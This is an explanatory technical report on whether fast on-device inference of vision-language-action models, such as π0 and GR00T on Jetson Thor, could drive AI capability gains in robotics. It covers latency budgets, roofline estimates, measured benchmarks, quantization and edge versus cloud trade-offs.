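# Fast on-device deep learning and robotics as a possible next source of AI capability gains

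## The proposal and what is needed to judge it

On-device inference in robotics means running a trained neural network on a computer that the robot carries. The usual alternative is to send the robot's camera images over a network to a server, which computes the next movement and sends back instructions. Meanwhile, the objects in front of the robot keep moving. Since 2025, companies have released AI models for robots that are small enough to run locally, and robot computers powerful enough to run them. Many people in the field expect AI's next large advances to come from machines that act in the physical world, and some of them think fast onboard computing will make those advances possible.

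### The argument and the people who make it

The argument has no single founding text. It turns up in pieces, in product announcements and the opening pages of technical papers. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Many physical tasks need a response within tens or hundreds of milliseconds (the speed premise).
2. A network cannot guarantee a response that fast (the network premise).
3. Chips small enough for a robot to carry can now run models with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, at the necessary speed (the chip premise).
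4. Robots with such models can learn a wide range of tasks (the learning premise).

The conclusion is that new applications open up for robots.

Google DeepMind's version of the argument is based on the limits of networks. In *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, Parada (2025) gave two reasons for releasing a robot model that runs locally: some applications are sensitive to latency, the time from an observation to the action computed from it, and some places have a patchy connection or none. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) wrote that many robotic applications have to work without network delay or internet access. Missing coverage is the stronger reason, because faster servers can't make up for it.

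Nvidia, which sells the Jetson line of robot computers, emphasizes the role of the chip. In *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Unlocks Real-Time Reasoning for General Robotics and Physical AI*, Su writes that the Jetson Thor has 7.5 times the AI computing power of its predecessor, the Jetson Orin, and that robots can now do visual reasoning that used to be too slow for changing surroundings. Su also quotes Sebastian Scherer, who heads a robotics lab at Carnegie Mellon University: "We can only do as much as the compute available allows." Nvidia has since added Cosmos 3 Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model that generates robot actions on the device.

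Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, makes the boldest claim. In *Helix*, it introduced a model that runs entirely on the robot's own low-power processors, and called it "immediately ready for commercial deployment" for that reason. But a robot whose model runs onboard can still drop things too often, or cost too much, for anyone to want it. All three companies also have a commercial interest in their claims.

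Some researchers expect robotics to be the next stage of AI but doubt that onboard computing is the best way to run it. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) believe that the next wave of AI will centre on physical machines, but in *Offload or Overload*, a measurement study from Microsoft and UC Berkeley, they found the onboard processors they tested inadequate for the work. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) call physical AI the frontier in *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, and argue for running the most computationally demanding part of a robot's model in a datacentre.

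### What would count as a capability gain

People who predict "capability gains" from onboard robot models can mean quite different things, and the evidence for one will not do for another.

A capability gain may mean that a robot does something no robot could do before. Fast games are a popular example. Machine Design's *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times* describes a method called VLASH that lets general-purpose robot models play ping-pong and whack-a-mole. Specialised machines have played table tennis for years, so what is new is that a general model can do it. VLASH gets its speed by computing the next movement during the current one. The gain could be attributed to onboard computing only if the same robot failed at the same task with a remote model and succeeded with a local one.

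A more modest claim is that on-device models would let more people use abilities robots already have. A robot that folds laundry in a laboratory, with a server in the next room, might do it in a house with bad Wi-Fi if the model ran on the robot itself. The robot would have no new skill, but many more people would benefit from it. The relevant evidence is prices, battery life and the records of working robots.

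The most ambitious claim is that AI in general becomes more capable. Parada calls Gemini Robotics 2 a milestone on the way to "AGI [artificial general intelligence] in the physical world". In *π0*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) make a fuller case. They argue that models trained on web text and pictures learn about physical interaction only through descriptions, and that human-like versatility in the physical world will require training on data from robots. But a robot can collect such data while its model runs on a server, so onboard computing helps only indirectly, if it leads to many more robots being used and their data then improves the models.

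The large AI gains of 2026, such as those in mathematics and software, came from models that ran in datacentres, on tasks that don't need an immediate answer. Chiam and colleagues point out that developers of language models have no hard latency limit and very large budgets, so they build the model first and find hardware for it afterwards. A robot maker starts with hardware that the robot can carry and that fits the budget.

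### One action, from camera to motor

Most of the systems at issue are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Black and colleagues introduced π0, a widely used VLA with 3.3 billion parameters, and timed each of its stages on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. With these timings, we can trace a single action through the model.

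Suppose a two-armed robot with three cameras is told to fold a shirt. The images go first to the vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers called tokens. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia's research arm, reports that the encoder has about 400 million parameters and converts each 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 tokens. Three images give 768 tokens, and a typical instruction adds about 32. This stage takes 14 milliseconds.

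All 800 tokens then pass through a language model of about 2 billion parameters. The model was trained on web images and text before any robot data, and the robot's general knowledge of shirts and sleeves comes from that earlier training. The pass takes 32 milliseconds. The system stores the intermediate results from this pass so that the next stage can use them repeatedly without recomputing them.

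That next stage is the action generator, which Black and colleagues call the action expert. It is a smaller network of about 300 million parameters, and it also receives the current angles of the robot's joints. It starts with 50 future actions filled with random numbers and refines them in ten passes, known as denoising steps. Each pass applies the same rule:

A(new) = A(old) + 0.1 × v(A(old), o)

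Here A is the set of 50 actions, o is the observation (images, instruction and joint angles), and v is the correction the network computes. In training, the network received recorded human-guided movements mixed with random noise and learned the direction from the noise back to the movement. Ten steps, each applying a tenth of the correction, therefore turn the random numbers into a usable motion in a total of 27 milliseconds.

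An action is a list of targets, such as a position for each joint, and for a two-armed robot of this kind the list has 14 numbers. A low-level controller then drives the motors towards those targets. The whole calculation takes 73 milliseconds, or 86 when a mobile robot connects to the graphics card over Wi-Fi. Black and colleagues label the shorter time "on-board", but they measured it on a desktop card, so it is little evidence for or against the chip premise.

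Other designs change the last stage. Autoregressive models produce one number at a time, each depending on those before it, so 50 actions for 14 joints take 700 successive outputs. World action models generate a video of the predicted future and derive the actions from it, which takes far more computing. Helix splits the work between a slow model and a fast one. The slow model, with 7 billion parameters, condenses the scene and instruction into a list of numbers 7 to 9 times a second. A network of 80 million parameters combines the latest list with fresh images to issue commands 200 times a second.

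### Why a fast control rate is not a fast reaction

Each call to π0 produces 50 actions, which form an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. The control rate is the number of motor commands the robot carries out per second, in hertz (Hz). Most of the robots in the π0 experiments had a control rate of 50 Hz and executed 25 actions of each chunk before calling the model again, so the model ran about twice a second.

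If something slips just after the camera has taken its picture, the robot may not react for about 0.67 seconds. It spends 86 milliseconds computing a chunk from the outdated image, half a second executing it, and another 86 milliseconds computing a chunk from a new image. The Wi-Fi link accounts for only 26 milliseconds of the total, so moving the model onto the robot would barely shorten the delay, even with an onboard chip as fast as the desktop card. Executing fewer actions per chunk would shorten it a great deal, but Jiang and colleagues note that the model then has to run more often and the movement can become less smooth.

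Asynchronous inference can ease the problem. The computer works out the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so the robot need not pause between chunks. However, the new chunk may not fit the motion already under way. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) describes a remedy. If the calculation takes three time steps, the software fixes the first three actions of the new chunk to those the robot will already have executed, and generates the rest to follow on smoothly. Each new chunk is still based on an old image.

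### The three places a model can run

"Onboard" means on the robot, and an edge server is a computer near it, usually in the same building. The cloud is a datacentre that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Jiang and colleagues assumed the following network delays in their calculations, and added the time to transfer the images.

| Place | Connection | Base delay, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard | None needed | None |
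| Edge server | Ethernet cable | 0.05–0.1 ms |
| Edge server | Wi-Fi | 2.5–3.5 ms |
| Edge server | 5G or 4G | 10 ms or 25 ms |
| Cloud | Local link, then a long-distance one | Local delay plus 10–100 ms |

Computers farther from the robot can be more powerful. Chiam and colleagues report that a single current datacentre processor draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, while a whole humanoid robot uses a few hundred watts in normal motion. The robot could not power or cool such a chip. Companies have chosen differently among the three places, and a model can also be split between two of them. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a design in which the large part of the model runs in the cloud on slightly old images, while a small vision encoder and action generator on the robot use the current ones.

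### Where each doubt strikes

The premise that robots need fast responses is plausible, but how fast is hard to establish. Jiang and colleagues set a target of 10 to 100 milliseconds based on the frame rates of ordinary cameras, which do not show how quickly a task requires a robot to respond. Lee (2026), in *Beyond LLM Serving*, gives a more direct reason for speed: if a calculation overruns its deadline, the robot acts on stale observations and succeeds less often. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot handing someone a hot coffee, which it could spill in their lap if it responds too slowly. Yet the same company's robots struck matches and plugged in network cables with delays of more than 300 milliseconds. How many valuable tasks need a faster response is an empirical question, and the required speed probably differs a lot between tasks such as catching a falling cup and folding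 a towel.

Doubts about latency apply to both the network and chip premises, because the total delay is what affects the robot. In one typical case from Physical Intelligence, a mobile robot using a remote model waited 139 milliseconds, of which the network took 21 and the model 97. A faster remote computer can easily make up the 21 milliseconds lost to the network. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a desktop graphics card reached over Wi-Fi would respond faster than a Jetson Thor on the robot, and *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports up to about three times lower latency from a nearby server. The older Jetson Orin is slower still, and *EagleVLA* (2026) reports that it takes about 1.4 seconds per call for π0.5, the successor to π0. But onboard hardware is improving, and *VLA-HWBench* (2026) describes local inference as increasingly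 feasible.

The network premise holds up only in its claim that a network can't guarantee timely delivery. Pohland and colleagues found that Wi-Fi delay rises from a few milliseconds on an idle network to tens of milliseconds on a busy one, and Chiam and colleagues call jitter, the variation in delay, the biggest problem. A robot that usually gets its instructions in time can still fail when they arrive late.

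Cost mostly affects the conclusion. An application may be unprofitable even if the chip runs the model fast enough because, as Chiam and colleagues observe, the manufacturer has to pay for a computer in every robot before any robot brings in revenue. Running the model on the robot also drains its battery, and *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* cites a resulting loss of up to about 45% of operating time.

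The shortage of data threatens the learning premise. Language models could learn from the web, but somebody has to record robot movements, often by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of demonstrations covering 68 tasks, and still gave π0 further training on selected examples for difficult jobs such as laundry folding. Progress has continued since, and in November Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA so far in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, with improvements in dexterity and reliability. Chiam and colleagues think new sources of data are easing the shortage, but consider it an open question whether making robot models larger will improve them as it did language models.

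The chip premise and the learning premise must also hold for the same model, and model size could prevent this. Chiam and colleagues place most leading robot models between 5 and 14 billion parameters, compared with trillions for the largest language models, and think that affordable onboard hardware limits what a robot's model can do. Physical Intelligence expects robot chips to improve, but it also expects the best models to grow along with the datasets, and it does not want to be limited forever to models that fit on a mobile robot. If so, the models that can learn a wide range of tasks will be too large to run fast on the robot.

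## Calculations of how fast a robot's own computer could run a model

Engineers can check part of the chip premise without a robot. A chip's specifications give its peak arithmetic speed and how fast it reads memory, and a model's design determines how much arithmetic and reading each action requires. Together these give the shortest time the chip could take to produce an action, even for a model that nobody has trained yet. If that time is too long for the task, only a smaller or more efficient model or a better chip can help. If it is short enough, the premise may still fail, because real programs run slower than the chip's peak speeds allow.

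### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, introduced the standard method for such estimates, originally for ordinary multicore processors. A chip has to do arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications), and it has to fetch data from memory. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time for each operation:

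T = max(FLOPs ÷ peak FLOP/s, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

If the first term is larger, the operation is compute-bound, and faster memory won't help. If the second is larger, it is memory-bound, and extra arithmetic units go unused. The boundary, called the ridge point, is the chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Williams and colleagues described a processor with more than four times the peak speed of its predecessor but the same memory bandwidth. Programs that did less than one operation per byte ran no faster on the new processor.

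For a neural network, the ridge point corresponds to a number of tokens. In each pass, the chip fetches every weight (a parameter of the network) once and does one multiplication and one addition with it for each token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so a pass does about one FLOP per byte for each token. A Jetson Thor's ridge point of about 945 FLOPs per byte therefore corresponds to about 945 tokens, and an RTX 4090 desktop card's to about 164. A denoising step in π0 handles only 50 tokens, one for each future action, which is far below both, so the chip spends nearly all of the step fetching weights.

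*rMuscle* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, during a denoising step on Thor, one block of layers in π0.5 needs 1.1 microseconds for arithmetic and 29.6 microseconds for reading memory. In the language model, which handles many more tokens, the two times are almost equal, at 228 and 237 microseconds.

A comparison of two real chips fits this account. In *Characterizing VLA Models*, Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026) tested Thor and the older Jetson Orin with a 7-billion-parameter model that generates its output one token at a time. They credited Thor with five times Orin's arithmetic speed, but the model ran only 1.4 times as fast on Thor, close to its 1.34-fold advantage in memory bandwidth.

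World action models that generate video, such as Cosmos-Policy, depend more on a chip's arithmetic speed than π0.5 does. Lee found that on an RTX 4090, compute-bound operations took 77% of the computing time for Cosmos-Policy, while memory-bound operations took 58% for π0.5.

### π0 worked by hand

Thor's peak speed on an ordinary network is about 258 trillion FLOPs per second (TFLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's specifications list twice that, 517 TFLOP/s, but only for "sparse" networks, in which many weights are zero and the chip can skip them. Thor's memory bandwidth is 273 gigabytes per second (GB/s). An RTX 4090 has a lower arithmetic peak, 165 TFLOP/s, but reads memory at 1,008 GB/s.

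The table applies the formula to the three stages of π0, which have 0.4, 2 and 0.3 billion parameters. Each stage performs two FLOPs per parameter per token, and the action generator runs ten times. The larger time for each stage is in bold.

| Stage | Tokens | TFLOPs | Weights read | Thor: arithmetic / reading | RTX 4090: arithmetic / reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 768 | 0.61 | 0.8 GB | 2.4 / **2.9 ms** | **3.7** / 0.8 ms |
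| Language model | 800 | 3.2 | 4 GB | 12.4 / **14.7 ms** | **19.4** / 4.0 ms |
| Action generator, ten steps | 50 | 0.3 | 6 GB | 1.2 / **22.0 ms** | 1.8 / **6.0 ms** |
| Sum of the larger times | | | | **40 ms** | **29 ms** |

Thor is slightly faster on the first two stages. It is slower on the smallest network because it has to fetch 0.6 GB of weights ten times, which takes more than half of the total time. Using four denoising steps instead of ten would cut the total from 40 to about 26 milliseconds.

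In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues released VLA-Perf, a program that does this calculation operation by operation. It counts all the data that each operation reads or writes, whereas the hand calculation counts only the weights, and its result for Thor is higher, at 52.6 milliseconds. In both calculations, action generation is the longest stage on Thor, and memory limits all three stages.

The second of these results is less certain for the language model, which is close to Thor's ridge point. Jiang and colleagues assumed that Thor's peak was 400 TFLOP/s, Vishwanathan and colleagues 500, and Zhou and colleagues 250. Estimates differ more for the Orin: *vla.cpp* (2026) puts its ridge point at 104 FLOPs per byte, which would make π0's language model compute-bound, while *EagleVLA* uses a ridge point of about 2,000 or more and classes the same stage as memory-bound. The classification matters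 to programmers because running a compute-bound stage alongside a memory-bound one saves time, while two memory-bound stages slow each other down.

Nvidia has announced a smaller module, the T3000, with about 40% of the top Thor module's peak computing power and the same memory bandwidth, 273 GB/s. Nvidia says the two perform similarly on robot models. The same formula predicts similar speeds for action generation. But if 16-bit speed falls in proportion to peak computing power, π0's language model would become compute-bound and take about 30 milliseconds instead of 15.

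### How close real software comes

Jiang and colleagues tested VLA-Perf against a version of π0 that Ma, Zhou and colleagues had tuned by hand for the RTX 4090 in *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025). With three cameras, VLA-Perf gives a theoretical time of 30.4 milliseconds. The tuned version took 36.8 milliseconds, so it ran at about 83% of the theoretical speed. With one camera, it ran at 73%.

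That is a favourable case. On the same card, Ma and colleagues timed Physical Intelligence's published code at 67.6 milliseconds and a plain version written in PyTorch, the usual research software, at 113.9 milliseconds. The plain version launches more than a thousand small operations from a Python program, and the graphics card repeatedly waits for the next instruction. Recording the sequence of operations once and replaying it roughly halved the plain version's time. The rest of the gain came from removing redundant calculations and merging operations.

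Most robot models have had no such tuning. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) applied the same formula to a model for steering a rover. On an RTX 5090, the calculated minimum time per call was 108 milliseconds, and the measured time was 225 milliseconds. On Thor, which the study did not test, the calculated minimum was 340 milliseconds, so the model in its present form cannot make three calls a second there.

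The gap can be much wider on robot computers. *EagleVLA* reports 448 milliseconds for π0 on Thor, about 11 times the hand calculation. The gap also varies by stage. *VLA-HWBench* found that, after heavy optimization, denoising steps on Thor took 1.6 to 1.8 times their theoretical minimum, while the language-model stage of π0.5 took 3.7 times its minimum. Preparing the camera images on the ordinary processor also takes time, which the roofline calculation leaves out.

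Some estimates assume that the computer runs below its peak speed. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) assumes that an Orin achieves 40% of its peak arithmetic speed, which puts π0.5 near the Orin's limit at five calls a second. But no single percentage suits every program, and the measurements above range from about 9% to 83% of the theoretical speed. A calculated minimum of 40 milliseconds is therefore good evidence that Thor cannot run this version of π0 in 20 milliseconds, but weak evidence that it will run it in 50 milliseconds.

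### How size uses up the time

Jiang and colleagues treat ten calls a second as acceptable, which allows 100 milliseconds per call. If a designer replaced π0's language model with one of 14 billion parameters, the upper end of the range that Chiam and colleagues gave for most leading robot models, the weights would take up 28 GB. Thor would need 103 milliseconds just to read them once, which is already over the limit. Including π0's original vision encoder and action generator, each call would take about 128 milliseconds, or just under eight calls a second.

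VLA-Perf's results for larger models are worse because Jiang and colleagues also enlarged the other parts. The B100 in the table is a datacentre processor with a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

| Parameters in total | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion (π0) | 19.0 calls/s | 32.2 calls/s | 314.4 calls/s |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 calls/s | 8.0 calls/s | 73.6 calls/s |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 calls/s | Does not fit | 39.7 calls/s |
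| 81.3 billion | Does not fit | Does not fit | 9.6 calls/s |

In the 9.1-billion-parameter version, the action generator grows to 1.5 billion parameters. Reading it ten times takes 110 milliseconds on Thor, more than twice as long as reading the much larger language model once. Designers who want an onboard model to have more general knowledge would therefore do better to enlarge the language model and keep the action generator small.

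Quantization, or storing the weights in fewer bits, eases the limit. At 4 bits the 14-billion-parameter language model shrinks to 7 GB, which Thor could read in 26 milliseconds. Thor also does arithmetic faster on 4-bit numbers, so the calculation would take less time than the reading. The whole of π0 would need only about 10 milliseconds per call, which is close to the rate of 100 calls a second that Jiang and colleagues describe as high performance. These figures assume ideal conditions. When *vla.cpp* tested 4-bit weights in Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 on a desktop card, the model file shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 GB, the speed rose by 8%, and successes in simulation fell from 196 to 190 out of 200.

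Faster memory would help too, but perhaps not enough for the largest models. Vishwanathan and colleagues simulated models of up to 100 billion parameters on hypothetical robot computers, some with memory chips that do part of the arithmetic themselves. Even with a bandwidth of 2,180 GB/s, the large models stayed well below ten calls a second. The simulated models generate step-by-step reasoning before acting and need a full pass for each output token. At 16 bits, a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 GB, so reading it at that bandwidth would take about 92 milliseconds per token. A model that generates all its actions together avoids most of those passes, so the result is less discouraging for designs like π0.

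### Memory of the past, action generation and two-speed designs

π0 acts on the current images alone. A robot that has to remember which drawer it has already searched needs earlier ones as well. Jiang and colleagues calculated what happens if the model keeps its intermediate results from past observations, each consisting of three camera images. With 100 past observations, Thor's time rises from 52.6 to 123 milliseconds. With 1,000 it rises to 768, while a B100 needs 85.

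Most of the increase on Thor comes from the action generator. The stored results for 1,000 observations take up 13.2 GB, and the chip has to read them in each of the ten denoising steps, which takes almost half a second in total. At ten observations a second, 1,000 observations cover only 100 seconds. Long visual memory is therefore harder to fit on a robot than basic arm control, at least if the model stores everything it has seen.

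Longer action chunks add little time. On a B100, predicting 250 actions instead of 50 lengthens the call by 11%, because the chip fetches the same weights either way. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) uses the spare arithmetic capacity to generate several candidate chunks at the same time, and calculates that Thor is still memory-bound with 20 of them. Producing the numbers one by one is by far the slowest option. For a chunk of 50 actions with 14 numbers each, Jiang and colleagues found it about 100 times slower on a B100 than π0's method. By the hand calculation, Thor would need 700 passes of 14.7 milliseconds each, or more than ten seconds.

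Two-speed designs such as Helix save time by running the large model less often. Jiang and colleagues modelled a version of π0 in which the language model runs five times a second, and the vision encoder and action generator use the rest of the time. On Thor, the language model then takes up a tenth of each second, which leaves time for 27.8 rounds of the faster part, 1.46 times the original rate. The gain is modest because π0's slow action generator still runs in every round. The benefit of a two-speed design therefore depends heavily on how small the fast part is. Thor could read the 80 million weights of Helix's fast network, at 16 bits each, in 0.6 milliseconds.

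### Onboard, nearby or in the cloud

For a model that runs elsewhere, VLA-Perf adds a network time for each transfer:

T(network) = network delay + bytes ÷ network bandwidth

In one case, a robot connects over 4G to a nearby server with a B100. The delay is 25 milliseconds each way. The published totals imply that the camera images come to slightly less than 50 kilobytes, which take about 20 milliseconds to upload. The B100 runs π0 in 3 milliseconds, so the robot waits about 73 milliseconds in total, almost all of it for the network.

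| Where π0 runs | Connection | Calculated latency |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, Jetson Thor | None | 52.6 ms |
| Edge server, B100 | 10-gigabit Ethernet | 3.3 ms |
| Edge server, B100 | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms |
| Edge server, B100 | 5G | 27.8 ms |
| Edge server, B100 | 4G | 73.0 ms |
| Cloud, B100 | Cable, then a fast long-distance link | 23.4 ms |
| Cloud, B100 | 4G, then a slow long-distance link | 273.4 ms |

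Jiang and colleagues conclude that onboard computing is faster than a server only when the connection is poor, such as 4G or a link to a distant datacentre. For π0, the server's advantage may be smaller than in the table. If a 4-bit version ran in 10 to 20 milliseconds on Thor, a server reached over Wi-Fi 7 could save at most about 12 milliseconds, less than the 20 milliseconds between commands at 50 Hz. The server's advantage grows with the size of the model. The 9.1-billion-parameter model takes about 256 milliseconds on Thor and about 19 on the server, including the network.

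In these calculations, splitting the model between the robot and a server over a wireless connection is slower than running everything on Thor. If the server runs the language model and the robot runs the action generator, the robot cannot begin until the server has sent it about 15 megabytes of intermediate results, which takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. The split was worthwhile only over a 10-gigabit cable, and few mobile robots are connected by cable. The finding does not apply to designs in which the robot keeps working with slightly old results from the server.

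The network term is a fixed number, so none of these figures include jitter.

### Speed without success

Jiang and colleagues use hypothetical larger versions of π0 and assume throughout that the models are accurate enough for their tasks. Their formula therefore counts any cut in computation as an improvement, even if it makes the robot clumsier, as using fewer denoising steps might. Zhou and colleagues argue that robot models use so few steps that each one changes the movement substantially, and that later steps do not make up for a skipped one.

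Asynchronous inference raises the same difficulty. In VLA-Perf's slowest cloud case, overlapping the transfers with the computing raises the rate from 3.7 to 50.5 calls a second. Each call still returns an action based on images that are 273 milliseconds old, and only an experiment can show whether that delay makes a robot drop the cup.

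## Measured speeds of robot models on onboard computers

Researchers measure a model's speed by loading it onto a robot's computer, giving it a recorded observation and timing how long it takes to produce actions. The measured time includes delays that a roofline calculation leaves out, such as those from slow software and preparing the camera images. The results support the chip premise for a few models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, which a Jetson Thor can run more than 20 times a second with specially written software. Most published models run much more slowly.

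### Eighteen models on two computers

The broadest comparison is *VLA-HWBench*, which researchers at the National University of Singapore and 0G Labs released in October 2026. It tests 18 widely used open models with 0.45 to 8 billion parameters on two computers that a robot could carry, the Jetson Thor and AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. The two computers read memory at similar speeds, but Thor's peak arithmetic speed is more than four times higher. MolmoAct2 has two ways of generating actions, so there were 19 configurations.

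Each configuration received the same input from LIBERO-10, a set of simulated household tasks: two camera images, the state of the robot and an instruction. The researchers ran 20 calls to warm up and then took the median of up to 100 more. They used the software that each model's developers had released, without optional speed-ups, and divided every call into seven stages:

1. Preparing the images and text on the ordinary processor
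2. Copying them to the graphics processor
3. Encoding the images
4. Running the language model
5. Generating the actions
6. Converting the actions into the robot's units
7. Everything else, such as pauses between stages

The time per call ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds on Thor, and from 114 milliseconds to 17.9 seconds on the AMD computer. The table gives nine of the results for Thor.

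| Model | Parameters | How it generates actions | Actions per call | Time per call | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | Denoising | 30 | 77 ms | 2.6 ms |
| VLA-Adapter | 1.5 billion | All at once | 8 | 93 ms | 11.6 ms |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | Denoising | 16 | 119 ms | 7.4 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 billion | All at once | 8 | 250 ms | 31.3 ms |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | Denoising | 50 | 405 ms | 8.1 ms |
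| MolmoAct2 | 5.4 billion | Denoising | 10 | 553 ms | 55.3 ms |
| MolmoAct2 | 5.4 billion | One token at a time | 10 | 1,275 ms | 128 ms |
| DeepThinkVLA | 2.9 billion | Written reasoning, then actions | 10 | 2,396 ms | 240 ms |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | One token at a time | 8 | 6,293 ms | 787 ms |

LIBERO's controller carries out 20 actions a second, so a model has to produce one every 50 milliseconds on average. Ten of the 19 configurations did this on Thor, and nine did on the AMD computer. This criterion favors models with long action chunks. π0.5 passes easily because it produces 50 actions in 405 milliseconds, but the robot takes 2.5 seconds to carry them out, without adjusting to what happens in the meantime. Only X-VLA and VLA-Adapter reach ten calls a second, which Jiang and colleagues treat as acceptable.

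### The number of passes matters more than size

Parameter count explains only 9% of the variance in latency on Thor and 15% on the AMD computer, when both quantities are on a logarithmic scale. VLA-0 has about a fifth more parameters than GR00T N1.7, for example, but takes 53 times as long. Action generation, the longest stage in 14 of the 19 configurations on Thor, consists of passes that have to run one after another:

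T(action generation) ≈ N × t

N is the number of passes and t is the time per pass. GR00T N1.7 refines its actions in four denoising steps of about 16 milliseconds each. VLA-0 outputs its actions as decimal numbers, and each token requires a pass through the language model. It needs 208 tokens at about 30 milliseconds each, which accounts for 6.2 of its 6.3 seconds.

Better software alone would not make VLA-0 much faster. Thor needs up to 27 milliseconds just to read the model's 3.75 billion 16-bit weights once, so each pass already runs close to the chip's limit. A faster VLA-0 would need fewer tokens or smaller weights. VLA-0's own LIBERO evaluation uses only the first action from each call. A robot that worked this way would make one small movement every six seconds.

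The cleanest comparison is between two versions of MolmoAct2 that use the same weights. The version that generates tokens one by one takes 2.3 times as long as the one that uses denoising. DeepThinkVLA spends about 91% of each call writing out its reasoning. Skipping the reasoning cuts the time from 2,396 to 142 milliseconds, but *VLA-HWBench* did not test whether the model still completes its tasks without it.

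The number of tokens can also depend on the scene. Over 24 frames from one episode, the latency of MolmoAct2's token version varied by 122% of its median. Running a model on the robot therefore doesn't always remove jitter, although the latency of most denoising models varied by only a few per cent.

Among models that generate actions in the same way, larger ones still take longer. OpenVLA-OFT has 5.2 times as many parameters as VLA-Adapter and takes 2.7 times as long. The benchmark includes no model above 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't contradict the calculation that models with tens of billions would be too slow or too large for Thor.

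### From 318 to 44 milliseconds

Four of the 19 configurations ran faster on the AMD computer than on Thor, even though the AMD computer has a much lower peak speed. SmolVLA, for example, took 140 milliseconds on the AMD computer and 191 on Thor. Thor's graphics processor was probably waiting for instructions from its slower CPU, since software that reduces this waiting made SmolVLA 2.9 times faster on Thor but only 1.3 times faster on the AMD computer.

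The researchers then applied a series of speed-ups to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the only two of the 18 models for which every speed-up was available. To keep the workload the same throughout, they had π0.5 produce 10 actions instead of 50 and process two images instead of three, which lowered its time before any speed-ups from 405 to 318 milliseconds.

| Software on Thor | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
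| As released, no speed-ups | 318 ms | 119 ms |
| Compiled | 128 ms | 117 ms |
| Fused kernels, 16-bit | 73 ms | 81 ms |
| Fused kernels, 8-bit | 48 ms | 61 ms |
| Fused kernels, 8-bit and 4-bit | 44 ms | 46 ms |

**Compiling** turns the model's Python program into a fixed sequence of operations that the graphics processor can replay. This cuts the number of separate launches in each call to π0.5 from about 13,000 to 15. The compiler also switched some 32-bit multiplications to a faster, less precise format. GR00T N1.7 gained almost no speed, because Nvidia's recipe compiles only the action generator. That stage became 1.4 times faster, but the vision encoder and language model slowed down.

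**Kernel fusion** reduces how often a graphics processor reads and writes memory. A kernel is a small program that runs on the processor. Ordinarily, one kernel multiplies two sets of numbers and writes the result to memory, and the next reads it back to rescale it. A fused kernel does both jobs before it writes anything. The benchmark used FlashRT, an open-source engine that replaces the whole PyTorch program with fused kernels. *Real-Time Inference on Thor & RTX Pi0.5/GR00T N1.6/1.7*, by FlashRT's developer, argues that typical inference software is designed for large batches of requests rather than small ones. A robot usually has just one request at a time.

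Engineers can also remove repeated work. *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, a tutorial from Nvidia's Jetson AI Lab, explains that some of the action generator's intermediate results depend only on the images and the instruction. Nvidia's software computes them once and reuses them in all four denoising steps. Together with fusion and lower precision, this cut action generation from 45 to 17 milliseconds.

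**Quantization**, in its simplest form, stores each number as a small whole number and keeps one scale for the whole group:

scale = largest absolute value in the group ÷ 127

stored number = original number ÷ scale, rounded

The 127 is the largest whole number in a signed 8-bit format. If the largest value in a group is 2.54, the scale is 0.02, and a weight of 0.333 becomes 17, which stands for 0.34. With 4 bits, the largest whole number is 7, so the scale grows to 0.363 and the same weight becomes 1, which stands for 0.363, a rounding error about four times as large. The formats in the table, FP8 and NVFP4, use floating-point numbers, whose values lie closer together near zero. NVFP4 limits the error further with a separate scale for each small block. Converting between formats also takes time, and *FlashRT*, the developer's introduction to the engine, lists fused conversion among the engine's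 methods.

Running π0.5 with 8-bit numbers saves 25 milliseconds, and using 4-bit numbers saves only about 4 more. FlashRT's fastest version of π0.5 uses 4 bits for just part of the language model and 8 bits almost everywhere else. It takes 44 milliseconds, more than four times the roughly 10 milliseconds that the hand calculation gave for a fully 4-bit π0. GR00T N1.7 gains more from 4-bit numbers because its whole action generator runs on 4-bit weights.

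After these changes, the ten denoising steps of π0.5 take 19 milliseconds, the language model 15 and the vision encoder 6. In GR00T N1.7, the longest stage is now preparing the images and text on Thor's CPU, which takes 39% of the call. A third of that stage is spent waking 14 software threads that go idle while the graphics processor works. Most of the rest runs on a single core, and AMD's processor does the same work five times faster. A better graphics processor would not shorten this stage, but some software changes probably would.

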